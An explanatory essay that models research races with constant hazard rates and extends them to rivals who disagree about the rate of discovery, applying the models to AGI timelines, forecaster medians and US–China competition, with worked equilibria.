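# Research Races Whose Rivals Disagree About When the Breakthrough Will Come

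## How economists model a race for a discovery

A research race is a contest in which two or more parties pay for work towards the same discovery, and the first to make it takes most or all of the reward. The standard example is the patent race, in which firms pursue the same new product or process and choose how much to spend on research in the hope of filing first (Belleflamme, 2013, *Patent races*). Economists have modelled such contests mathematically since the late 1970s, and the same tools are now used to study the competition to build advanced AI. In the standard models, all rivals agree on how fast effort turns into discovery. Rivals who disagree about that will also disagree about when the breakthrough is likely to come and what the prize is worth today, and so perhaps about how hard to work.

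### Players, effort, prize and discounting

The smallest version has two players, say two laboratories. Each chooses its effort, meaning the research it pays for at a given moment. At least past some point, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the tenth team of researchers adds less per dollar than the first. The laboratory that makes the breakthrough first collects a prize V, and the other usually gets nothing. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) says that a firm "succeeds" if it perfects the device and "wins" if it does so before any rival. The distinction matters in her model because an imitator can collect a smaller reward after another firm has won.

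Money is worth less today the later it arrives. With a discount rate r of 5% a year, a prize of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth about 61 today. A laboratory deciding how much to spend therefore cares about when the breakthrough will come as well as who makes it.

The last element of these models is chance. Spending more improves a laboratory's odds of making the discovery earlier but does not guarantee it. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the early models, Vickers (1985) describes each laboratory as accumulating knowledge at a rate it chooses, while nobody knows in advance how much knowledge the discovery will require.

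### The hazard rate and the wait

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the breakthrough comes, given that it has not come yet. In the simplest models it is proportional to effort, so a laboratory exerting effort x has a hazard of λx, where λ (the rate parameter) is the hazard produced by one unit of effort. With λ = 0.02 a year and five units of effort, the hazard is 0.1 a year.

To get from the hazard to a date, cut time into short slices. In each slice of length dt the breakthrough arrives with probability 0.1 × dt, provided it has not arrived already. The chance of getting through many slices in a row without it is the product of the chances of getting through each one, and as the slices shrink that product approaches e^(−0.1t). For a general hazard h:

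P(no breakthrough by time t) = e^(−ht)

A constant hazard h gives an exponential waiting time with mean 1/h and median 0.693/h. If the hazard is 0.1 a year, the mean wait is 10 years and the median is 6.9. The breakthrough has a 9.5% chance of coming within the first year, a 63% chance of coming within ten years, and a 13.5% chance of taking more than twenty. These long waits pull the mean well above the median, so a forecaster who says "ten years on average" and another who says "even odds within seven" may hold the same belief.

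Economists call the exponential wait memoryless because time already spent searching does not bring the discovery closer. Suppose a laboratory has searched for s years and found nothing. The chance that it goes at least t more years without success is e^(−h(s+t))/e^(−hs) = e^(−ht), the same as on the first day. After fifteen years without success at a hazard of 0.1, the expected wait is still ten more years. In Reinganum's version, each further piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to complete the invention.

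Memorylessness holds only for a player who is certain of the hazard. A player who is unsure of it will learn from fifteen years without a discovery that the hazard is probably lower than it had hoped. Memorylessness also means that past work makes no difference to the current odds, so nobody can be ahead and a head start gives no advantage. Vickers therefore remarks that the models are, strictly, not models of races at all. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues make the same criticism in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their model, a firm's hazard rises with the time it has already spent on research, and two firms would both lose money if both stayed in to the end. The firm that starts first then keeps the higher hazard throughout and reaches the break-even point first. Its rival foresees this and drops out at once, however small the head start.

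Economists kept the memoryless version because it is easy to work with. It may be a fair description of research toward a single breakthrough when success depends on one idea that nobody can foresee, but it poorly describes work that consists of known steps done in order.

### Two searches at once

Suppose one laboratory searches with hazard a and the other with hazard b, and their chances of success are independent. The probability that neither has succeeded by time t is e^(−at) × e^(−bt), or e^(−(a+b)t). The wait for the first success is therefore also exponential, with hazard a + b.

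The odds of winning follow almost as quickly. In any short slice of time before the end, the first laboratory succeeds with probability a × dt and the second with probability b × dt. So if a breakthrough has just occurred, the odds that it belongs to the first are a to b, whether it came in the first month or the thirtieth year:

P(the first laboratory wins) = a/(a + b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the joint hazard is 0.15, the mean wait falls to 6.7 years, and the first laboratory wins two times in three. If both laboratories have the same λ and exert efforts x and y, the first laboratory's chance of winning is λx/(λx + λy). The λ cancels, so each laboratory's chance depends only on its share of the total effort. The expected wait depends on λ and the total effort (the racing intensity).

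The assumption that rivals' luck is independent may fail when two laboratories try the same approach, because the success of both may depend on the same fact of nature. Vickers considers the extreme case, in which their luck is perfectly correlated. A laboratory that is behind in knowledge then has no chance of an immediate discovery, because its rival would already have found anything it could find now.

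Discounting fits in neatly. The present value of the first laboratory's chance at the prize is aV/(a + b + r). The discount rate sits in the denominator beside the rival's hazard, and it has the same effect on the prize as one more competitor would. If the laboratory also pays c a year for as long as the race lasts, its expected gain is

W = (aV − c)/(a + b + r)

W, the continuation value, is the present value of what the player expects to gain from the current state of the race onward. Because the race is memoryless, W stays the same until the race ends.

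### Best response and equilibrium

What a laboratory should do depends on what its rival does. A best response is the effort that is best for a player given its rival's effort. Some invented figures make the idea concrete. The prize is 100 and the discount rate 5%. A laboratory can go slowly, with a hazard of 0.05 at a cost of 1 a year, or fast, with a hazard of 0.10 at a cost of 4.5 a year. The formula for W then gives these expected gains:

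| | No rival | Slow rival | Fast rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 40.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Go fast | 36.7 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Left alone, the laboratory does better to go slowly. Against a rival of either speed it does better to go fast, since waiting now carries a risk of losing everything. (The direction of the response depends on how the laboratory pays for its research, here year by year.)

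A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the example's equilibrium, both laboratories go fast and each expects 22. Both would do better if both went slowly, because each would then expect 26.7. But if both were going slowly, either laboratory could gain 0.8 by speeding up, and it would have no reason to count the 6.7 its rival would lose.

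When players can react to events, the Nash equilibrium condition alone allows too many outcomes, including some that depend on threats nobody would carry out. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that, in the model with experience, there would be an equilibrium in which the firm with the head start gives up if its rival could commit itself to research no matter what. Without that commitment, the leader has no reason to believe the rival's threat to continue. Game theorists therefore usually require a "perfect" equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best one from every situation that could arise, including those the players never expect to reach.

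A Markov perfect equilibrium also limits what the players' plans may depend on. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, informally describe a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. Players respond to the current state of the race, regardless of how it came about, so old grudges and broken promises have no effect. For example, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms choosing how fast to advance. The hazard in their model is that of a disaster, whereas in a patent race it is that of a discovery. The state consists of each firm's capability and the level of capability that is currently safe, and a Markov strategy assigns a speed to every combination of the three.

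In a race for one memoryless breakthrough, the state is simply whether the race is on or over. If nobody has succeeded by next year, next year's race is a copy of today's, so a Markov strategy is a single level of effort that the player keeps up until the end. This is less restrictive than it looks. Reinganum let firms vary their effort with time and with everybody's accumulated knowledge, and in her equilibrium effort did not depend on knowledge. Effort did rise over time, but Vickers traced that to two special features of her model. The race is void after a final date, and research costs are discounted but the prize is not, so the prize grows steadily in value relative to the cost of pursuing it. When he discounted both alike and moved the final date off to infinity, effort was constant, at the same level as in a much simpler model.

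### What the first models were for

The economists who built these models between 1979 and 1982 wanted to know whether competition is good for technical progress, not to forecast any particular invention. Loury's 1979 paper, the first of them, contrasted Adam Smith's tradition, which favours competitive markets, with Joseph Schumpeter's, in which temporary monopoly rewards innovation. A patent race involves both, since firms compete for the right to be a monopolist.

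Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compared the speed of research, the number of independent laboratories and the riskiness of their projects under different market structures. They found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. Markets may research too fast while taking too few risks. The example above shows one source of the excess speed, because part of what a laboratory gains by accelerating is its rival's loss. The example leaves out everybody who would benefit from having the invention sooner, and counting their gain would make the speed less excessive. Belleflamme describes the same tension in patent policy, where races can speed up discovery, particularly when firms try different ideas, but firms with the same idea duplicate one another's work and all but one of them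 get nothing for their spending.

Reinganum found that the effect of competition on technical advance depends on patent protection. In her analysis, adding rivals makes each firm work harder if patent protection is perfect, but may slow every firm down if imitators can share the reward. Loury had earlier found that each firm does less as rivals join, even with perfect patents. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) reversed his result by changing only the timing of the firms' payments.

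### Whose hazard?

Economists studying market structure sensibly made the firms alike, so that differences in the outcome could come only from the number of firms or the patent rules. Reinganum's firms are identical and also share the same beliefs. She writes that the probability of success at each level of knowledge may be objective or "a subjective distribution upon which all players agree". The model can be solved as long as the players share a hazard, but the solution correctly predicts how long a race will last only if that hazard is also correct.

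The people who lead and fund competing efforts to build advanced AI disagree by years about when it will arrive. Suppose two laboratories exert five units of effort each. One believes that λ, the yearly rate of discovery per unit of effort, is 0.02 and expects the breakthrough in five years on average. The other believes that λ is 0.01 and expects it in ten. They can still agree that each has an even chance of winning, because λ cancels from the formula for that chance, but they value the race differently.

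Rivals can disagree about the technology in a Nash equilibrium. Each has to predict the other's effort correctly, but it can do so while believing the other is mistaken about the technology. It is less clear which of them will work harder. The laboratory with the higher estimate of λ expects more from each unit of its own effort, but also from each unit of its rival's, and it expects the race to end sooner whatever it does.

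## State what the rivals disagree about and put rates on it

Two laboratories that predict different dates for the same breakthrough may disagree about how quickly effort produces progress, which of them is the better laboratory, or whether anybody can make the breakthrough at all. They may also disagree about what the prize is worth, even if they predict the same date. Each disagreement enters the equations at a different point and changes effort differently, so a modeller has to distinguish them before solving the model.

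### Four disagreements

In an invented race, two laboratories exert five units of effort each, the prize is 100 and the discount rate is 5%. The table shows what one laboratory would expect under five different beliefs. The last column gives the present value of its chance at the prize, before research costs.

| Belief | Own chance of winning | Average wait | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology optimist: λ is 0.02 for both sides | 50% | 5 years | 40.0 |
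| Technology pessimist: λ is 0.01 for both sides | 50% | 10 years | 33.3 |
| Confident in its own ability: λ is 0.02 for itself, 0.01 for the rival | 67% | 6.7 years | 50.0 |
| Doubts feasibility: λ is 0.02 or zero, at even odds | 25% | 5 years if possible, otherwise never | 20.0 |
| Expects a prize of only 50: λ is 0.02 for both sides | 50% | 5 years | 20.0 |

When the rivals disagree about the technology, each applies its own rate λ to both laboratories. Since λ cancels from the chance of winning, the optimist and the pessimist agree on the odds and differ only about when somebody will win. If one laboratory exerts six units of effort and the other four, both rivals give the first a 60% chance.

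A disagreement about ability works the other way round. Suppose each laboratory thinks that λ is 0.02 for its own effort and 0.01 for its rival's. Both expect the breakthrough in 6.7 years on average, and each thinks it has a two-in-three chance of winning. Those chances add up to more than one, so at least one laboratory is wrong about who is more likely to win. Together they value their prospects at 100, whereas an outsider who agreed that the joint hazard was 0.15 would value them at 75.

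A modeller who averages a laboratory's beliefs about λ will confuse doubt that the breakthrough is feasible with pessimism about how soon it will come. A laboratory that gives even odds to λ = 0.02 and λ = 0 has an average λ of 0.01, the same as a pessimist who is certain that λ = 0.01. But the pessimist values its chance of winning the prize at 33.3, and the doubter values its chance at 20. The pessimist is sure that somebody will eventually collect the prize, while the doubter thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody ever will. Rivals who disagree only about feasibility still agree on who would win if the breakthrough were possible.

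Disagreement about the prize changes V but not the dates or probabilities. In the table, the laboratory that expects half the prize starts with the same value as the doubter. Their values diverge later because only the doubter becomes more pessimistic as years pass without a breakthrough.

The debate about racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive work, mixes all of these together. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would bring a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough of a lead to dominate everybody else), a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or soon will be. In the model's terms, the first assumption is about λ, the next two are about V, and the last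 is about the rival's effort. A government could accept the claim about λ and still see little reason to race if it doubted that the winner would dominate.

In practice, these beliefs tend to go together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. The "dominance" group expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within years and thinks its first owner will gain overwhelming power. The "replacement" group expects slower progress and no decisive advantage for anybody. A model that gives these two groups different λ but the same V therefore leaves out their disagreement about what winning is worth. The "extinction" group largely shares the dominance group's dates but expects humanity to lose control of what it builds. Its λ is therefore also high, and it differs from people who want to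 race only in that its V is negative.

### Open disagreement and private information

A laboratory that learns its rival expects the breakthrough much sooner may conclude that the rival knows something it doesn't, or that the rival is wrong.

If the disagreement comes from private information, the players start from a shared prior (the same probabilities before any evidence) and then see different evidence. Suppose both laboratories begin with even odds on λ = 0.02 and λ = 0.01. Each runs a secret pilot experiment, which goes well with probability 0.8 if λ is high and 0.2 if it is low. The first laboratory's experiment goes well, so it now gives the high rate an 80% chance and hires a large team. The second laboratory's goes badly, so it gives the high rate a 20% chance and hires a small team. Each can then infer the other's result from the size of its team. The good and bad results cancel,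 and both laboratories return to even odds. Their average estimates of λ, which were 0.018 and 0.012, both become 0.015.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both people know the probabilities, that both know that both know them, and so on without end.

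The proof starts with the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. This set divides into pieces, one for each thing the first person might have observed. Because her probability is common knowledge, it must be the same in every piece, so it is also the average over the whole set. The second person's observations divide the set differently, but by the same argument his probability is also the average over the set. Since they share a prior, the two averages are the same, so their probabilities are equal.

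So rivals who keep openly stating different values of λ must either lack common knowledge of each other's views or have started from different priors. In open disagreement, the players have different priors. Each knows what the other believes and thinks it is mistaken, so a pessimist who sees the optimist hire a large team learns nothing about λ.

Economists have long argued over whether a modeller may assume that players have different priors. The case for a common prior, known as the Harsanyi doctrine after the game theorist John Harsanyi, is that people with the same information ought to hold the same beliefs, so any difference must come from evidence. A second objection to different priors is that a modeller who can choose them freely can explain almost any behaviour. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, reviewed the arguments and found that none of them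 makes it irrational to have a prior of one's own. Standard decision theory treats both tastes and probabilities as personal, yet economists let people differ in their tastes while insisting that they share their probabilities. Long experience of the same repeated event might bring two people's beliefs together, but a breakthrough that happens once gives them little such experience. The second objection is still fair, and one remedy is to take the players' rates from forecasts they have already published.

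AI forecasters sometimes disagree openly and sometimes defer to each other. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work together at the AI Futures Project and use the same model and data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), published in April, gives their medians for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was the middle of 2028 and Lifland's was the middle of 2030. They are unlikely to be hiding evidence from each other, so most of that gap looks like open disagreement. But in the group's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo used a slower trend for AI's effect on programmers' speed than his own reading of the data suggested, partly because Lifland and another researcher thought the trend was slower. In the April post, he also gave a little weight to the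 views of company researchers who expect AI to automate AI research sooner than he does. People inside a company can see its unreleased models, so private information probably matters more between laboratories than between forecasters.

In an equilibrium with different priors, the optimist and the pessimist each predict the other's effort correctly, but each calculates its best response using its own value of λ. The true λ doesn't enter either calculation. A modeller needs it only to predict how long the race will actually last.

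Players who disagree about λ are still assumed to agree on one another's effort. The usual defence is that effort is easier to see, because rivals can watch each other hire, build and buy. This is only partly true for AI. In its August update, the AI Futures Project kept its 12% estimate of China's share of computing power while admitting that it didn't have a great sense of the actual figure. If one side badly misjudges the other's effort, the race is out of equilibrium, and changing the priors about λ won't fix that.

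### From a date to a rate

A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the breakthrough is as likely as not to have come. Let m be the wait from the day of the forecast to that date. Under a constant hazard h the median wait is 0.693/h, so h = 0.693/m, where 0.693 is ln 2. The hazard is also λ times the total effort E that the forecaster expects from everybody in the race. So:

λE = ln 2/m

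A laboratory that expects even odds of a breakthrough within seven years believes the joint hazard is about 0.1 a year. If it expects ten units of total effort, its estimate of λ, the hazard per unit of effort, is 0.01.

Asking the same laboratory how likely it is to win brings out any disagreement about ability. If it answers 60%, it assigns a hazard of 0.06 to itself and 0.04 to its rival. Dividing each hazard by that side's effort gives a λ for each side. If both sides exert five units of effort, the laboratory's estimate of λ is 0.012 for itself and 0.008 for its rival.

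Three sets of forecasts show how far apart the medians are. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expect most members of their panel to agree that AGI exists. Under the institute's definition, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The third set comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where about 1,800 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020). Their median was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. The hazards below are calculated with the formula; the forecasters did not publish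 them.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median wait | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | 2.25 years | 0.31 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | 4.25 years | 0.16 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | First general AI system announced | 6.5 years | 0.11 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 21 years | 0.033 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 24 years | 0.029 |

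The top hazard is more than ten times the bottom one, but it would be wrong to give two rivals rates in that ratio, because the two hazards are for different milestones. An AI could replace a company's programmers years before it outperformed a good lawyer, accountant and architect at an affordable price, and the panel might take longer still to agree that it had. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestone on the same day, and their hazards differ by a factor of 1.9. That factor is a much better guide to how far two informed rivals might differ about λ, although two colleagues may well agree more closely than two governments.

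Forecasts that don't give a median cannot go into the formula. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that very powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". That is an earliest plausible date, and his median could be any time after it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, gave "probably three to five years" for human-level AI. If four years is a fair reading of his median, his hazard was about 0.17.

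The modeller also has to account for the chance that the breakthrough never comes. The institute's experts gave a median of 2050 on condition that the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert put the probability of that at 80%. For someone who holds both views, the overall probability reaches one half when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That moves the overall median from 2050 to about 2057. A forecaster who thinks the breakthrough is more likely than not to be impossible has no median date, so the formula can't be used for her. The modeller should instead record the probability that λ is above zero and the rate if it is.

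### Checking for a constant hazard

Testing whether a forecaster believes in a constant hazard takes several quantiles, not just a median. Under a constant hazard h, the chance of success reaches 25% when e^(−ht) = 0.75, at t = 0.288/h, which is 0.415 of the median wait. It reaches 75% at twice the median wait. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts when AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The following table compares his forecast, counted in whole years from 2026, with two others.

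| Forecast | 25% point as a share of the median wait | 75% point as a multiple of the median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.415 | 2.0 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Alexander | 0.13 | 2.4 |

The experts' dates bunch together more than a constant hazard would imply. Their answers correspond to a hazard of 2.2% a year until 2039, 3.7% from then until 2050, and 4.6% until 2065. Some of that rise comes from the wording of the question, which told the experts to assume the event will happen before 2100. Under that assumption, the hazard must rise as 2100 approaches. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% removes most of this effect and gives hazards of 1.7%, 2.6% and 2.7%. The hazard is still lower before 2039, which makes sense if several steps have to come first or if effort will grow.

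The Metaculus dates are a little too spread out for a constant hazard. They imply a hazard of 9.7% a year at first, falling to 5.8% between 2033 and 2045. One would expect a falling hazard from a person who is unsure of λ and will lower her estimate if years pass without a breakthrough. A crowd can produce the same pattern even if each member is certain of a constant hazard, as long as those hazards differ. Alexander's forecast is the hardest to fit because it puts a quarter of the probability in the first year or two, after which the hazard is nearly flat at about 6%. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which implies a hazard of about 0.27 a year until 2030 and half that afterwards.

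A single rate can still serve as an approximation, but the choice of which quantile to fit matters. At a 5% discount rate, a prize that arrives in forty years is worth only 14% of its face value today, so the early part of the forecast matters most to what a laboratory does now. For the experts, fitting the median gives a rate of 2.9% a year and fitting the 25% point gives 2.2%, a modest difference. For Alexander, the median gives 9% and the 25% point gives 29%, so a modeller would be wise to try both.

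A panel's median also doesn't represent any particular expert's belief. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced the institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The result also depends on how analysts combine people's answers, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reworks a 2023 survey of AI researchers, recommends plotting the middle half of the individual curves as well as a summary. That spread is the useful part for a model of disagreement, because an optimist from the 25th percentile and a pessimist from the 75th resemble two rivals more than any average does.

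### A high rate or a lot of effort

A date alone determines only the product λE. The laboratory above that expects even odds within seven years might believe that λ is 0.02 and the world will supply five units of effort, or that λ is 0.01 and the world will supply ten. Both sets of beliefs give the same date, but the first is more optimistic about the technology and the second expects a harder race. If total effort turned out to be five units, a laboratory with the first set would still expect even odds within seven years, while one with the second would expect them within fourteen.

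This mistake is easier to make when effort is growing. If effort changes over time, the total effort up to the median date replaces E × m in the formula, so λ is 0.693 divided by that total. Suppose effort starts at five units a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and the median date is seven years away. Total effort is then 76 units, compared with 35 if effort had stayed constant, and λ is 0.009. A modeller who ignored the growth would get 0.020, and would mistake a forecaster who expects heavy spending for one who is very optimistic about the technology.

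AI forecasters do factor expected effort into their dates. Halstead noted in August that the spending figures in the AI Futures Project model dated from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more investment. That moves his date earlier without any change in his view of the technology. In the same update, the group admitted that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the group had given the question little thought and some members had assumed the opposite. From that update on, all its forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. This removes one source of confusion about effort, but it still doesn't provide a figure for effort to divide by.

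The best remedy is to ask each forecaster for two dates, one if total effort stays at today's level and one if it doubles. The first gives λ directly, since one can at least estimate today's effort. The second tests whether hazard is proportional to effort. If it is, doubling the effort should halve the median wait, so a forecaster who expects a much smaller reduction does not think λ is constant.

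### What Washington and Beijing believe

Accounts of US and Chinese views on AGI suggest that the two sides disagree about when it will arrive and what the winner would gain, and that people within each side disagree too.

On the American side, the heads of the leading companies have publicly predicted AGI within a few years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was imminent and that its first owner would gain lasting dominance, and how these ideas shaped the administration's controls on chip exports to China. The Trump administration has been more divided. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had more or less refuted. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as having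 the world run on American technology. Someone with that view can compete hard for customers while assigning AGI a low λ.

The Chinese government has said much less about AGI. According to Transformer, officials left it out of the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 cautiously mentions exploring paths towards general AI, but the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in 2025 that most of the country's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough. In the model, this view corresponds to a low λ, or to some doubt that current methods can lead to AGI.

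Chinese laboratories sound more like American ones. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive made it the company's primary objective. The Chinese laboratories spend much less, however. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

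Part of the disagreement is about what is worth winning. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts American investors, who expect large and imminent gains from the most advanced models, with a Chinese strategy of fitting cheaper models to particular industries. Chinese planners believe their approach will bring gains sooner, so China's leaders may also have short timelines, but for industrial uses of AI rather than for the most advanced models.

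Other evidence points towards a Chinese effort aimed at AGI, or at least the beginnings of one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but it also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about it. The AI Futures Project had predicted that Beijing would consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, but conceded in August that this had apparently not happened. Its forecasters, who say they are not China experts, still think that some people in China have begun to take AGI more seriously. The accounts of Chinese scepticism are also less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research Transformer drew on, and Rendall and colleagues quote him for their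 main conclusion. The CSIS analysts reached a similar conclusion separately, though they were writing about economic strategy.

Official statements are weak evidence of what either side believes, because the speakers want something from their audience. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch. American companies have since used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that some of them inflate it. If a Chinese official thought AGI was close, talking about it would invite tighter controls on the chips his country needs, so his silence shows little. Slogans are often about something other than timing. Donald Trump's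 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is about the size of the prize, and his claim that America leads China and will go on leading is about ability, so a modeller can't get a date from either.

Spending by governments and companies is harder to fake, but it can have more than one explanation. Low Chinese spending on the most advanced models could come from a low λ, a smaller prize or the high cost of effort for laboratories that cannot buy enough chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with so few chips and so little capital. The United States has since loosened some of its chip controls, which allows a partial test. If Chinese laboratories respond by spending heavily on ever larger models, the shortage was probably holding them back. If they can buy the chips but still put their money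 into factories and shopping apps, their λ or their view of the prize is the more likely explanation.

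## Solve the race for one breakthrough with two different rates

Once each rival has its own rate, a little calculus gives the effort each will choose. Suppose two laboratories are racing for one breakthrough, worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. An effort of x costs x²/2 a year, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost, and the payments stop when one of them wins. The laboratories openly disagree about the technology, not about who is better at research, so laboratory i applies its own rate, λ_i, to both sides' efforts.

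Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, solved this race for two identical firms that share one λ. The results below for two different rates are new calculations from the same equations.

### The effort rule

The formula for a player's expected gain was W = (aV − c)/(a + b + r), where a is its own hazard, b is its rival's and c is its yearly cost. Here a is λ_i x_i, b is λ_i x_j and c is x_i²/2, so:

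W_i = (λ_i x_i V − x_i²/2) / (r + λ_i(x_i + x_j))

The numerator is laboratory i's expected gain per year of racing, after paying for its research. As before, the denominator accounts for the discount rate and the chance that either side ends the race. The rival's belief, λ_j, doesn't appear in the formula, and laboratory i needs it only to predict x_j.

The laboratory picks the x_i that makes W_i as large as possible. A ratio reaches its maximum where the slope of the top divided by the slope of the bottom equals the ratio itself. The slope of the top is λ_i V − x_i and the slope of the bottom is λ_i, so (λ_i V − x_i)/λ_i = W_i. Rearranging gives the effort rule:

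x_i = λ_i(V − W_i)

The left side is the cost of the last unit of effort, since the slope of x²/2 is x. On the right side, λ_i is how much that unit adds to the yearly chance of a breakthrough, and V − W_i is how much the laboratory would gain from a breakthrough, because it would collect V but give up its place in the race, which was worth W_i. A laboratory with good prospects in the race therefore gains less from winning today.

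W_i still depends on the effort, so the rule isn't yet a solution. Substituting W_i = V − x_i/λ_i into the value formula and tidying up gives a quadratic equation:

x_i² + 2x_i(x_j + r/λ_i) − 2V(r + λ_i x_j) = 0

Its positive root is the best response to a rival's effort of x_j. Writing k for x_j + r/λ_i,

x_i = √(k² + 2λ_i V k) − k

### Why the efforts are complements

The quadratic also shows how effort responds to each belief and each rival. Its left-hand side rises with x_i, so anything that lowers that side at a given x_i raises the solution.

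Raising λ_i makes r/λ_i smaller and r + λ_i x_j larger. Both changes lower the left-hand side, so a player's effort rises with its own λ.

A small increase in x_j changes the left-hand side by 2x_i − 2λ_i V per unit, which equals −2λ_i W_i by the effort rule. W_i is positive because a laboratory can always choose an effort so small that its expected prize exceeds its cost. The left-hand side therefore falls, and laboratory i's effort rises with its rival's. Economists call the two efforts strategic complements.

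When a rival does more research, a laboratory's place in the race becomes less valuable, so the laboratory has more to gain by ending the race. Lee and Wilde found the same response in their model, where firms also pay for research throughout the race. Reinganum found that effort rises with λ under perfect patent protection, but in her model λ rises for every firm at once.

These results hold the rival's effort fixed. In equilibrium, a rise in one laboratory's λ also makes the rival work harder, which makes the first laboratory work a little harder still. Each response is smaller than the last, so the efforts settle down. A best response starts above zero, rises ever more slowly and never exceeds λ_i V. Substituting the first laboratory's best response into the second's gives a curve of the same shape, which can cross the 45-degree line only once. So there is exactly one equilibrium, whatever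 the two rates are. Doraszelski's proof covers only the symmetric equilibrium of identical firms.

### A worked example

Let the prize be 10 and the discount rate 5%. The table gives the equilibrium for three pairs of laboratories that agree and one pair that doesn't. Each laboratory calculates the value of the race using its own λ.

| Beliefs about λ | Effort of each | Racing intensity | Value of the race to each |
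|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| Both 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.32 |
| Both 0.2 | 1.40 | 2.81 | 2.98 |
| Optimist 0.2, pessimist 0.05 | 1.11 and 0.45 | 1.57 | 4.43 and 0.97 |

When the laboratories agree, x_i equals x_j and the quadratic gives the answer directly. For the mixed pair, one can start with the optimist alone, work out the pessimist's best response, then the optimist's response to that, and so on. The optimist's effort rises from 0.78 to 1.11 and the pessimist's from 0.44 to 0.45, after which both change by less than 0.01. Doraszelski's example, with a prize of 0.23, a λ of 1 and a discount rate of 5%, provides a check on the formula. He reports an effort of 0.167 for each firm, and the quadratic gives 0.166. The difference is due to rounding in his prize.

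The main effect of the disagreement is that the optimist exerts about two and a half times the pessimist's effort. Both laboratories give the optimist a 71% chance of winning.

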